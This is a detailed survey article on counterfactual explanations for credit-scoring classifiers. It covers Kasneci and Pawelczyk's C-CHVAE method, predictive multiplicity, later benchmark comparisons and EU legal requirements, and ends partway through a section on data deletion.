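# Gjergji Kasneci and Martin Pawelczyk on counterfactual explanations

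## Counterfactual explanations and the Kasneci–Pawelczyk collaboration

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different about a person for an automated system to decide in their favour. For example, a bank might tell someone that it refused them a loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), the starting point for later methods.

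Starting in 2019, Gjergji Kasneci and Martin Pawelczyk, then both at the University of Tübingen, studied when a person can rely on a counterfactual explanation. This depends heavily on things the explanation leaves out. For a loan applicant, hardly any real people may have the recommended profile, the bank may replace its model before the applicant returns, or the recommended change may get the loan approved without making the applicant a better borrower.

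The bank's system is a classifier, a model that takes in facts about an applicant, called features, and outputs yes or no. It usually computes a score first and approves everyone above a threshold. Researchers speak of recourse when the applicant uses a counterfactual explanation as advice on how to get a better decision. This advice may not involve changing immutable features, such as age.

A refusal usually has several counterfactual explanations. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) borrow the example of an applicant with five credit cards and $3,250 of debt. The applicant would have been approved with three cards, with $1,000 of debt, or with both a savings account and a retirement account. All three explanations are true of the same classifier, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them.

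### The objective of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell

The rule that Wachter and colleagues propose is to take the counterfactual closest to the person's real data. Write $x$ for those data, $x'$ for an altered version, $f$ for the classifier's score, $s$ for the score the person needs and $d$ for a measure of distance. The method then looks for the $x'$ that minimises

$$(f(x') - s)^2 + \lambda\, d(x, x').$$

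The first term grows as the score moves away from its target, and the second grows as the altered data move away from the person's original data. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

This is the form in which Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, write the objective. In the original, $\lambda$ multiplies the squared gap instead. Dividing the original expression by $\lambda$ turns one form into the other without moving the minimum, but the direction of the search reverses. Wachter and colleagues raise $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to the target. In the form above, $\lambda$ has to fall. (Pawelczyk and colleagues describe it as rising there too, which fits only the original placement.)

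A made-up example shows why. The score rises in a straight line from −1 at an income of £30,000 to the target of 0 at £45,000, and each £10,000 of income counts as one unit of distance. With $\lambda = 1$, the minimum is at £33,750, far short of the £45,000 needed for approval. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it is at £43,875, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ it is at about £44,890.

The answer also depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in all features, after dividing each by that feature's typical spread:

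$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, which is the median of everyone's distance from the feature's median value. A change of £1,000 therefore counts for little where incomes vary widely. Adding absolute rather than squared changes also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to explain.

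Their own experiment shows how much the choice of distance matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. Then they asked what changes would bring each student's prediction to the average. Plain squared distance, which ignores the different scales of the features, gave some absurd answers. With race restricted to its two recorded values, the nearest counterfactual gave one student a grade-point average of −1.6 and another 8.4. When they used the scaled distance on the same network, the students kept their original grade-point averages and their LSAT scores moved to between 32 and 36.

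### Understanding a decision and getting a better one

Two of the five students in that example were Black, and for both of them the counterfactual changed their race as well. One would have reached the average with an LSAT score of 33.5 and race recorded as white. This is worthless as advice but valuable as evidence that the model's prediction depends on race. Someone who wants advice should therefore treat race as immutable, while someone auditing the model for bias should let it vary. Wachter and colleagues point out, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part.

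Wachter and colleagues list three aims for explanations: helping a person understand a decision, giving grounds to contest it, and showing what to change for a better result in future. In the paper on predictive multiplicity, Pawelczyk and colleagues reduce these to two, understanding the model around one person's case and advising that person, and say that they study the second. Advice has to meet a higher standard. An explanation of why a bank refused a loan in March only has to be true of the model the bank used then, while advice has to be something the applicant can carry out and has to work when they reapply.

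In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) take a stricter view of what advice requires. They distinguish which profile would have got the loan from which actions would have led the applicant to that profile. The classifier alone is enough to determine the profile, but identifying the actions also requires knowledge of how the features causally affect one another. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more also resets their time with their current employer, which a lender may count against them.

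By this standard, the work of Kasneci and Pawelczyk mostly concerns target profiles. Their definitions measure how far away an approved profile lies, but include no causal model of how a person would reach it. Wachter and colleagues deliberately made the same choice, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to lay people. That is a fair defence when the aim is to check a decision for errors, but a weaker one when the applicant means to act on the answer.

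### The nearest profile and the nearest realistic one

The paper on predictive multiplicity divides existing methods into two camps. For the first, a good counterfactual is the nearest input that gets the desired decision. If approval means a positive score, the method solves

$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \|\tilde{x} - x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) > 0,$$

where $p$ is usually 1 (add up the absolute changes) or 2 (ordinary straight-line distance). Pawelczyk and colleagues call the result a sparse counterfactual. The name can mislead. Elsewhere in statistics "sparse" means that few features change, and with $p = 2$ the nearest approved input will often alter nearly all of them a little.

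The second camp adds the condition $p_{\text{data}}(\tilde{x}) > 0$, so the altered profile must lie where real data occur. The nearest profile that meets this condition is the data-support counterfactual. Every profile that meets it was already a candidate in the first problem, so the data-support counterfactual requires a change at least as large as the sparse counterfactual does.

In *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) imagine a 22-year-old without a college degree whom a bank has refused credit. One method suggests cutting credit card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and raising savings from $200 to $600. Another suggests reducing the number of loans elsewhere from five to two and raising monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000, which would lift the applicant from the 40th to the 95th percentile of incomes. Hardly anyone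 aged 22 without a degree earns $10,000 a month, although each number in the second suggestion is possible on its own and the applicant's age and education stay the same. Fixing the immutable features and keeping the others within a sensible range therefore does not rule out such unlikely combinations.

Taken literally, the formal condition is weak. If incomes followed a bell curve, every income would have a density above zero, and the two definitions would coincide. In practice, the methods look for a region where data are reasonably common. Nobody knows the true distribution, so the methods have to estimate it.

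The usual tool for this is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a person's data into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the data from the code. Because the decoder was trained on real people's data, a slightly altered code tends to produce another plausible person. A program can therefore search for counterfactuals in the latent space, the space of codes, instead of altering features one by one. C-CHVAE, the first method that Kasneci and Pawelczyk developed together, works this way.

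### The people and the papers

Kasneci led a research group at Tübingen from 2018 and supervised Pawelczyk's doctorate there. Their co-author on both 2020 papers, Klaus Broelemann, worked at Schufa, the German credit bureau. Kasneci worked there too, joining in mid-2014 and serving as chief technology officer from April 2017 to April 2022, according to the University of Tübingen's page *Prof. Dr. Gjergji Kasneci*. Both papers date from that period, but their title pages give only Tübingen as his affiliation. His Schufa role may matter to readers because a credit bureau has a stake in which explanations count as adequate, though anyone can check the proofs, and the code for C-CHVAE is public.

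Kasneci later moved to the Technical University of Munich, where he has been Professor of Responsible Data Science since 2023, according to TUM's profile *Prof. Dr. Gjergji Kasneci*. Pawelczyk was a research fellow at Harvard from 2021 and a postdoctoral fellow there from 2023 to 2025. He has held a tenure-track professorship in Vienna since February 2026, according to the University of Vienna's page *Pawelczyk, Martin*.

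Their main papers on counterfactual explanations, with the one important paper that Pawelczyk wrote without Kasneci, are these:

- 2019, workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS: *Towards User Empowerment*, an early version of the C-CHVAE work, by Pawelczyk, Johannes Haug, Broelemann and Kasneci.
- 2020, The Web Conference (WWW): the full C-CHVAE paper, by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci.
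- 2020, Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI): the paper on predictive multiplicity, the existence of several about equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases, by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci.
- 2021, NeurIPS: CARLA, a software library for comparing recourse methods, by Pawelczyk, Sascha Bielawski, Johan van den Heuvel, Tobias Richter and Kasneci.
- 2022, the statistics and machine learning conference AISTATS: the comparison with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, by Pawelczyk, Chirag Agarwal, Shalmali Joshi, Sohini Upadhyay and Himabindu Lakkaraju. Kasneci is not an author.
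- 2023, the machine learning conference ICLR: *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, by Pawelczyk, Teresa Datta, van den Heuvel, Kasneci and Lakkaraju.
- 2023, ICLR: *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, by Pawelczyk, Tobias Leemann, Asia Biega and Kasneci.
- 2024, preprint: *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), in which Kasneci and Pawelczyk, with co-authors, return to the question of the AISTATS paper.

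### What European law asks

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation. Partly for that reason, they recommended counterfactuals, which a company could offer voluntarily without disclosing how its model works.

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, that Article 15 of the regulation gives people subject to automated decisions a genuine right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, however, the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her showed that she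 had very good credit standing.

The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every computing step is enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

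The ruling does mention counterfactual information. The Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that, for profiling of this kind, the national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. Companies may still explain their decisions in other ways, and the passage does not require that the person be able to make the change. The Court ties the right mainly to expressing a view on the decision and contesting it, so a lender might satisfy the ruling with a counterfactual that would be useless as advice.

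The new Consumer Credit Directive gives lenders a second set of duties. It applies from 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary *Consumer credits* (2023). The directive covers small loans and buy-now-pay-later offers but excludes home purchase loans and credit above €100,000. When a lender assesses creditworthiness automatically, the consumer can demand human intervention. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, breaks this down into the rights to receive a clear and comprehensible explanation, to express one's point of view, and to request a review of the assessment and its outcome.

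## C-CHVAE: searching for counterfactuals among realistic people

C-CHVAE stands for Counterfactual Conditional Heterogeneous Autoencoder, with the V for "variational". To show why nearest-point methods can produce bad advice, Pawelczyk and colleagues drew 10,000 artificial points from three round Gaussian (bell-curve) clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1. Every point has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the classifier approves it if $x_2 > 6$. The shortest route to approval from the lower-right cluster is straight up, into a corner with no data.

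Two existing methods took that route and produced almost identical suggestions. AR, by Berk Ustun and colleagues, uses the coefficients of a linear classifier to calculate the smallest change that would alter its decision. Growing Spheres (GS), by Thibault Laugel and colleagues, tries random points around the person at increasing distances until the decision changes. Most of C-CHVAE's suggestions landed inside the clusters. For people at the lower right, reaching a cluster means changing $x_1$ as well, although the classifier does not use it.

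### Learning what realistic people look like

C-CHVAE moves the GS search into the latent space of a variational autoencoder. The encoder turns each person into a small cloud of probable codes instead of a single code. Training keeps these clouds close to a simple overall distribution, called the prior, so neighbouring codes tend to decode to similar people.

Immutable features get separate treatment. Write $x^p$ for them, $x^f$ for the features the person can change and $z$ for the code. The autoencoder learns how the changeable features vary among people with given immutable features. In the simplest version, training maximises

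$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x^f \mid z, x^p)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(z \mid x^f, x^p)\,\|\,p(z \mid x^p)\right],$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution over codes. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild a person's changeable features from their code. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution strays from the prior. For the 22-year-old loan applicant without a degree, the decoder should therefore suggest incomes and debts that are common among similar people.

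The full version replaces the prior's single bell curve with an equally weighted mixture of several. Pawelczyk and colleagues expect this to group similar people together in the latent space. In one of their two credit experiments, however, they appear to have used only one component, which makes the prior a single bell curve again.

"Heterogeneous" refers to the different types of data in a credit file. The decoder gives each feature its own probability distribution, which someone has to choose by hand. Monthly income gets a log-normal distribution, which rules out negative values, and counts such as the number of open loans get a Poisson distribution. An unordered feature such as occupation can have a probability for each category.

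### The search

After training, the encoder $m$ and the decoder $g$ stay fixed. The method then looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to the person's code that changes the classifier's decision:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\big(g(m(x^f; x^p) + \delta),\, x^p\big) \neq f(x^f, x^p).$$

The search for an approved profile goes as follows:

1. Encode the applicant's data as a code $\hat{z}$, and set the distance $r$ to zero.
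2. Draw random codes from a shell around $\hat{z}$, at distances between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$.
3. Decode each one, add the applicant's own immutable features, and run the classifier on the result.
4. If the classifier approves any of these profiles, return the one whose code is closest to $\hat{z}$. Otherwise, increase $r$ by $\Delta r$ and return to step 2.

The search stops when the codes leave the range found in the training data. It then returns no advice, on the grounds that no counterfactual is consistent with the data. This is sensible, since the alternative is to direct someone to a region with no data. But the check is crude because it uses only the smallest and largest training codes, and a code from an empty gap between two clusters would pass.

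The search needs only a classifier's yes-or-no decisions, so it works with any classifier, including decision trees. Attackers can use much the same search to fool a classifier. The search also doesn't require anyone to define a distance between feature values, such as two occupations. In effect, the trained autoencoder determines these distances, and a differently trained one might rank two suggestions in the opposite order.

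Because the search is random, two runs may give the same applicant different advice. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that it could easily return several counterfactuals, so that applicants can choose the one that suits them best. The version tested in *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) returned only one per case.

A more serious weakness is that the decoder reconstructs applicants imperfectly. Even an unchanged code will usually decode to an income and debts somewhat different from the applicant's real ones. The algorithm doesn't remove these accidental changes, so they become part of the advice.

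### Measuring whether advice is attainable

Pawelczyk and colleagues call a counterfactual attainable if it is not an outlier, is close to people whom the classifier correctly approves, and does not require too large a change. They take their scores for the first two conditions, proximity and connectedness, from Laugel and colleagues.

Proximity starts from $a_0$, the correctly approved person nearest to the counterfactual $\tilde{x}$. In the loan case this is someone whom the classifier approves and who did in fact repay. The score is

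$$P(\tilde{x}) = \frac{d(\tilde{x}, a_0)}{\min_{x \neq a_0} d(a_0, x)},$$

where the minimum runs over the other correctly approved people. Suppose the counterfactual lies 0.6 from $a_0$, and the nearest other such person lies 0.2 from $a_0$. The score is then 3, which means that the counterfactual is more isolated than the real person next to it.

Connectedness is 1 if a chain of points, each less than $\varepsilon$ from the next, links the counterfactual to a correctly approved person, and 0 otherwise. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes such a chain more likely, so the experiments use several values. Both scores require a distance between feature values, so evaluating C-CHVAE involves a choice that its search avoids.

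For the size of the change, Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two measures of their own. Let $Q_d(x_d)$ be the percentile of a person's value for feature $d$ in the whole population. The total and maximum percentile shifts are

$$\sum_d \left|Q_d(\tilde{x}_d) - Q_d(x_d)\right| \quad \text{and} \quad \max_d \left|Q_d(\tilde{x}_d) - Q_d(x_d)\right|.$$

For the 22-year-old, the suggestion of a much higher income and fewer loans elsewhere moves income from the 40th to the 95th percentile, a shift of 55, and loans from the 85th to the 65th, a shift of 20. The total is 75 and the maximum is 55. The rival suggestion, with less card debt and more savings, shifts each feature by 20 percentiles, so its total is 40 and its maximum is 20. (The paper has card debt rising from the 55th to the 75th percentile although the amount falls. This must be a slip, but a fall to the 35th would give the same shift.)

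Percentiles are easier to interpret than distances between codes, and they reflect that an extra $1,000 a month means more at some incomes than at others. But they treat every feature separately. The 95th percentile of all incomes may be the 99th among 22-year-olds without a degree, so the measure understates how hard the change would be for this applicant. It can also count one action twice, because a pay rise automatically lowers the ratio of debt payments to income and the total includes both shifts.

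### Tests on two credit data sets

The experiments with real data use two standard data sets. Give Me Some Credit records whether borrowers got into financial distress within two years. HELOC contains applications by American homeowners for a home equity line of credit, and the task is to predict whether they will repay within two years. Besides AR and GS, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested HCLS, a method by Michael Lash and colleagues that requires the user to set a budget and, for each feature, a cost and the direction in which it may move.

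On Give Me Some Credit, C-CHVAE did best on both proximity and connectedness. AR and GS scored about the same as each other, and HCLS did worst. The gap in the outlier score reached 20 percentage points, and the gap in connectedness widened as $\varepsilon$ grew. On HELOC, C-CHVAE did best on both measures at every setting.

The tradeoff was that C-CHVAE required larger changes. On Give Me Some Credit, its total and maximum percentile shifts were both higher than the other methods', and on HELOC its maximum shifts tended to be higher. Some increase is to be expected when counterfactuals must have data support.

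The comparison with GS is the most informative because both methods search at random in widening shells, both were used to explain a logistic regression model, and they differ mainly in the space they search. The HCLS result is less informative because HCLS ran on a different classifier, a support vector machine. It used a Gaussian kernel on Give Me Some Credit, where a linear version had failed to converge after several hours, and a linear kernel on HELOC. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that their choice of directions may also have worsened HCLS's results.

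These experiments used logistic regression, a linear model, so they did not test the claim that C-CHVAE works with any classifier. They also somewhat favoured C-CHVAE, because they scored every method on closeness to real data, which only C-CHVAE was designed to achieve.

### Likely profiles and feasible actions

A particular applicant may be unable to reach a profile that is common among real people. The training data show which profiles exist, but not who moved from one to another. An autoencoder trained on these data therefore can't distinguish a change that people often make from a difference between two groups whose members never move from one to the other.

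The experiments themselves contain examples. On HELOC, Pawelczyk and colleagues let the methods change the number of accounts that were ever at least 60 days overdue. An applicant can't reduce that number by doing anything. On Give Me Some Credit the changeable features include the number of times a borrower paid 90 days late. Declaring such features immutable would solve part of the problem. It would not help with features that can move in only one direction, for which C-CHVAE has no rule. (For AR, by contrast, the experimenters specified that the debt ratio could only fall.)

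C-CHVAE therefore doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual is attainable in the everyday sense. It usefully filters out combinations of features that hardly anyone has, but someone who knows lending still has to check whether the applicant could make the change.

### Later comparisons

In *CARLA*, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) used their software library to compare 11 methods. They did not include C-CHVAE, but they did include the method most like it, REVISE, by Shalmali Joshi and colleagues. REVISE also searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, but it follows the classifier's gradient instead of sampling at random.

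On Give Me Some Credit, with logistic regression as the classifier, practically all of the five nearest neighbours of REVISE's counterfactuals were people the classifier approved, compared with 49% for GS. But although the data set has only 11 inputs, an average of 9.59 changes per counterfactual were unnecessary, meaning that undoing any one of them alone would have left the applicant approved. REVISE probably changes so many features because its decoder reconstructs people imprecisely, as Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect. It also changed the applicant's age in about 96% of cases because it cannot hold features fixed, a problem C-CHVAE was built to avoid.

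The library later gained a version of C-CHVAE, which other researchers have used as a baseline. Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024), in *TABCF*, compared it with their own method and three others on five data sets, with 1,000 test cases each. These are their results for Give Me Some Credit:

| Method | Success rate | Numerical features changed | Categorical features changed | Distance in numerical features |
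|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 94% | 100% | kept fixed | 10.15 |
| DiCE | 98% | 89% | 19% | 3.78 |
| REVISE | 13% | 100% | 44% | 7.56 |
| C-CHVAE | 96% | 100% | 61% | 0.23 |
| TABCF | 100% | 86% | 61% | 0.42 |

C-CHVAE made the smallest changes but spread them over every numerical feature, as expected from an imprecise decoder. The small distance need not contradict the 2020 finding that its advice is harder to follow, because the two papers measure different things. Panagiotou and colleagues divide by each feature's standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate, so a short distance may still cross many percentiles. The figure of 10.15 for Wachter's method is suspiciously high for a search meant to find the nearest approved profile. Keeping the categories fixed may explain part of it, but poor tuning could as well.

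The comparison probably left out the "conditional" part of C-CHVAE. Panagiotou and colleagues list immutable features as future work, and a method that changes every numerical feature can't hold age constant.

The broadest recent test is in *CEL* by Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), who assembled 14 methods and 18 data sets. (They cite another paper for C-CHVAE, but the name and description match.) They report detailed results for seven methods that explain individual decisions, averaged over logistic regression and neural network classifiers, on data sets that include HELOC and Give Me Some Credit. C-CHVAE nearly always achieved the desired decision, and its counterfactuals lay where data are dense. It was also the fastest of the seven, averaging 11.7 seconds. Two methods, CADEX and PPCEF, found closer counterfactuals, and others changed fewer features. The results for C-CHVAE support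 the main claim of the 2020 paper and extend it to neural networks.

However, C-CHVAE may not always succeed on other data. In *FCx* (2026), it scored 98.87% for feasibility on a large census data set, but only 48.44% of its results changed the classifier's decision. The original algorithm returns only profiles that change the decision, so the other 51.56% may be people for whom the search found nothing. A lender would need to measure this failure rate on its own data before promising advice to every rejected applicant.

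### Faithfulness to the classifier

Pawelczyk and colleagues call counterfactuals "faithful", meaning faithful to the data, when they score well on proximity and connectedness. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) instead call a counterfactual faithful when it is consistent with what the classifier has learned about the data. They object that when a method uses a separate generative model, such as an autoencoder, to determine what is realistic, the explanation may reveal more about that model than about the classifier.

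Suppose a badly trained classifier approves anyone with more than 40 credit cards. C-CHVAE would be unlikely to reveal this, because hardly anyone has that many. It would look for a more ordinary profile that the classifier also approves, so the classifier would seem more sensible than it is.

To measure the problem, Altmeyer and colleagues generate inputs that the classifier scores highly for the desired decision. They start from random points and repeatedly adjust them to raise that score, adding some noise at each step. They define a counterfactual's unfaithfulness as its average distance from these inputs, and its implausibility as its average distance from real people in the desired class.

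They tested REVISE rather than C-CHVAE. On Give Me Some Credit, with a group of neural networks as the classifier, REVISE had an implausibility of 0.63, compared with 0.95 for Wachter's method, but the two had practically the same unfaithfulness (4.09 and 4.10). So the autoencoder made the advice more realistic without bringing it noticeably closer to what the classifier had learned. Their own method, ECCCo, reduced unfaithfulness to 3.84, but its implausibility was 2.13, more than twice that of Wachter's method.

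Plausibility and faithfulness don't always conflict. On a housing data set, with classifiers trained to model the data as well as classify them, REVISE produced more plausible and more faithful counterfactuals than Wachter's method. The objection therefore matters most when the classifier has learned an unrealistic model of the people it classifies. The objection very likely applies to C-CHVAE too, since it relies on the same kind of autoencoder, although nobody appears to have measured this directly.

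The objection would still apply with a better generative model. *CountARFactuals* (2024) replaces the autoencoder with adversarial random forests, which are based on decision trees, are easy to train and handle categories naturally, but the idea of what is realistic still comes from outside the classifier.

Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, concludes that pursuing plausibility above all else is misguided because it can lead people to trust untrustworthy systems. This is a strong argument against using C-CHVAE to audit a lender's model, but a much weaker one against using it for recourse, which is what Kasneci and Pawelczyk had in mind. An applicant mainly needs a realistic profile that the lender's classifier would approve, and C-CHVAE checks this approval directly, at least for the classifier in use at the time.

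## Whether advice survives a change of model

An applicant may need a year to pay down debt as a bank advised, and by then the bank may have retrained its model or replaced it with an equally accurate one. In the paper on predictive multiplicity, Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether advice calculated from one model, $f$, still works under another, $g$. They also consider a lender with several equally good models and no strong reason to prefer any of them. The advice then depends on a nearly arbitrary choice of model, even if the lender never changes its model afterward.

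*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for conflicting predictions from equally good models. Two models that each classify 80% of applicants correctly could disagree on up to 40% of them if they make their mistakes on different people.

The 2020 paper contains three propositions about the cost of advice, followed by an experiment. The experiment turns out to be the stronger part.

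### The price of staying near real data

Data-support advice never costs less than sparse advice, as the definitions already imply. Pawelczyk and colleagues add that it costs at most twice as much:

$$c_D \le 2\,c_S.$$

The proof starts from the sparse counterfactual $x_1$, which lies at distance $c_S$ from the applicant's data $x$. It then steps from $x_1$ to the nearest realistic profile, $x_2$. The applicant is a real person, so $x$ is a realistic profile too, and $x_2$ can't be farther from $x_1$ than $x$ is. The two steps together therefore cover at most $2c_S$.

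This works only if the classifier still approves $x_2$, which the proof assumes but the proposition doesn't list as a condition. Suppose there is one feature, everyone's value lies between 0 and 1 or between 10 and 11, and the classifier approves values above 1.5. An applicant at 1 needs a change of just over 0.5. But the real data nearest to 1.5 are at 1, where the classifier refuses. The nearest approved profile with data support is at 10, which requires a change of 9, about 18 times the change the sparse counterfactual requires.

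The bound can thus fail when a gap in the data separates refused applicants from approved ones. The two kinds of advice also differ most in these cases, so a lender would want reassurance here but can get little from the bound.

### The cost of satisfying two models

The second proposition concerns the smallest change that gets an applicant approved by both $f$ and $g$. Pawelczyk and colleagues bound its average over everyone whom at least one of the models refuses. They assume that people with scores just below the threshold are also close to approval in terms of their features. In the simplest case, the distance to a profile that both models approve is at most a constant $\alpha$ times the larger of the applicant's two shortfalls, where a shortfall is how far a score lies below zero. The bound is then

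$$\overline{\text{cost}}(f,g) \le \alpha\left[B_f + B_g + \Delta(f,g)\right],$$

$$B_f = 2R_f\, m_f + \pi_f\, a_f - (1-\pi_f)\, b_f,$$

with $B_g$ defined in the same way for $g$. All the terms in $B_f$ describe the people whom $f$ refuses:

- $R_f$ is the model's error rate among them, and $m_f$ is the largest shortfall.
- $\pi_f$ is the share who would in fact have repaid, and $a_f$ is their average score.
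- $b_f$ is the average score of those who would not have repaid.

The only mistake a model can make in this group is to refuse someone who would have repaid, so $R_f$ and $\pi_f$ are equal. The models' overall accuracy doesn't appear in the bound. Both average scores are negative or zero, so the last term raises the bound when the model gives bad risks very low scores.

The new term is $\Delta(f,g)$, the average of $|f(x) - g(x)|$ over everyone whom at least one model refuses. An applicant with scores of −2 and −6 has to make up the larger shortfall, 6, which is half of 2 + 6 + 4, where 4 is the difference between the scores. The proof applies this identity to everyone and then averages.

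A weakness of this measure of disagreement is that multiplying all of $g$'s scores by ten can make $\Delta$ much larger without changing any of $g$'s decisions. The paper's illustration also sets the disagreement to zero wherever both models refuse, which is right only if their scores there are equal.

The bound is also loose. When the two models coincide, it is twice an earlier bound by Berk Ustun and colleagues for a single linear model, though Pawelczyk and colleagues write that it reduces to that bound. The doubling arises because the proof counts each shortfall twice. The proof also relies on an assumption missing from the proposition, that $f$ and $g$ don't give widely different predictions for the same person. And because the bound only limits how hard advice can be to carry out, it can't show that multiplicity makes it hard.

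### Negative surprise

The third proposition is meant to establish whether sparse or data-support advice has the larger increase in cost when it must also satisfy a second model. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this extra cost "negative surprise". For a method $M$, either sparse ($S$) or data-support ($D$), their score $\bar{s}_M$ is the average cost of satisfying $f$ divided by the average cost of satisfying both models. A score of 1 means that the second model adds no cost, and lower scores mean that it adds more.

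Write $C_f^M$ and $C_g^M$ for the average costs of satisfying each model alone. If the disagreement term is the same for both methods, the proposition reads

$$\frac{C_g^D}{C_f^D} < \frac{C_g^S}{C_f^S} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \bar{s}_S > \bar{s}_D.$$

Under this condition, sparse advice would be the more robust of the two. The algebra in the appendix points the other way. It uses the bound

$$\bar{s}_M \le \frac{1}{1 + C_g^M/C_f^M + \alpha k/C_f^M},$$

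where $k$ is the shared disagreement term. The condition makes the second term in the denominator smaller for data-support advice. The third is no larger either, because data-support advice costs at least as much under $f$. The bound is therefore higher for data-support advice. The inequality is not a typing error confined to the preprint, since Pawelczyk and colleagues print it the same way in the published version.

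Reversing the inequality would suit the paper's argument but would not repair the proof, because a higher upper limit on one score doesn't make that score higher. The limit is also wrong. If $g$ is identical to $f$, then $k = 0$ and the two costs are equal, so the score could be at most 1/2, but by definition it should be 1. The error arises because the proof treats a quantity below the upper bound on the cost as if it were below the cost itself.

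The score doesn't always stay between 0 and 1 either, because its two averages cover different people. Suppose $f$ approves values above 10, $g$ approves values above 11, and the applicants are at 0 and 10.5. The first needs a change of 10 to satisfy $f$ and 11 to satisfy both models. The second, whom only $g$ refuses, needs a change of 0.5. The average change is 10 for $f$ and 5.75 for both models, so the score is about 1.7, even though the stricter model made approval harder for both applicants. The proposition therefore doesn't settle which kind of advice is more robust.

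### Testing the advice on other models

In the experiment, Pawelczyk and colleagues generated advice from one model and counted how often other models also approved the recommended profiles. They compared C-CHVAE with the sparse methods GS and AR on Give Me Some Credit and HELOC. The other models came from a search over settings for linear models and random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each had an error rate within 0.05 of the original's. This margin is fairly generous, since a model that is right 75% of the time counts as equivalent to one that is right 70% of the time.

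They tested transfer within each family (from one linear model to another, for example) and between the two families. AR works only with linear models, so they could not use it when the advice came from a random forest. C-CHVAE's advice survived most often in every task and for almost every model. The exception was HELOC, where it did slightly worse than GS when advice from a random forest was tested on a linear model.

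The share of advice that survived differed greatly between datasets, which the ranking does not show. On Give Me Some Credit, roughly half or more of the advice remained valid even when a random forest replaced the linear model. On HELOC, only about 4% to 14% remained valid after the same change, whichever method had produced it. C-CHVAE did better there than the other two methods, but an applicant could not have relied on any of the three.

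The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of data support. C-CHVAE again required larger changes than GS and AR, which stop close to the threshold, so some of its advantage may come from moving people farther into the approved region. A fairer test would have let GS and AR continue past the threshold until their changes were as large as C-CHVAE's.

One refused applicant from Give Me Some Credit, aged 36 with three dependants, shows how the recommendations differ:

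| Feature | Now | GS | AR | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times 30–59 days late | 3 | 2.77 | 2 | 0 |
| Times 60–89 days late | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Times more than 90 days late | 4 | 4.08 | 4 | 0 |
| Monthly income | 2,700 | 2,699.92 | 2,700 | 2,753.82 |
| Share of available credit in use | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Debt ratio | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Open credit lines and loans | 3 | 3.03 | 3 | 3 |
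| Real estate loans | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |

GS recommends a negative number of real estate loans. AR recommends that the applicant be 60 to 89 days late two more times, which presumably works only because this model has learned an odd weight for that feature, and another model may not have. C-CHVAE recommends a record without late payments, like that of most people the classifier correctly approves, and almost any sensible credit model would score that record favorably.

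This is a plausible explanation of why C-CHVAE's advice transfers. But the change that makes the advice robust is undoing seven late payments, which the applicant can't do.

### Deleting a few training records

A model can also change because people ask a company to delete their data, as European law allows. In *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to Be Forgotten* (2022), Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues looked for the few records whose deletion would invalidate the most advice given to other people.

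For a linear regression model, removing record $i$ changes the model's weights by

$$d_i = (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i \cdot \frac{r_i}{1 - h_{ii}}.$$

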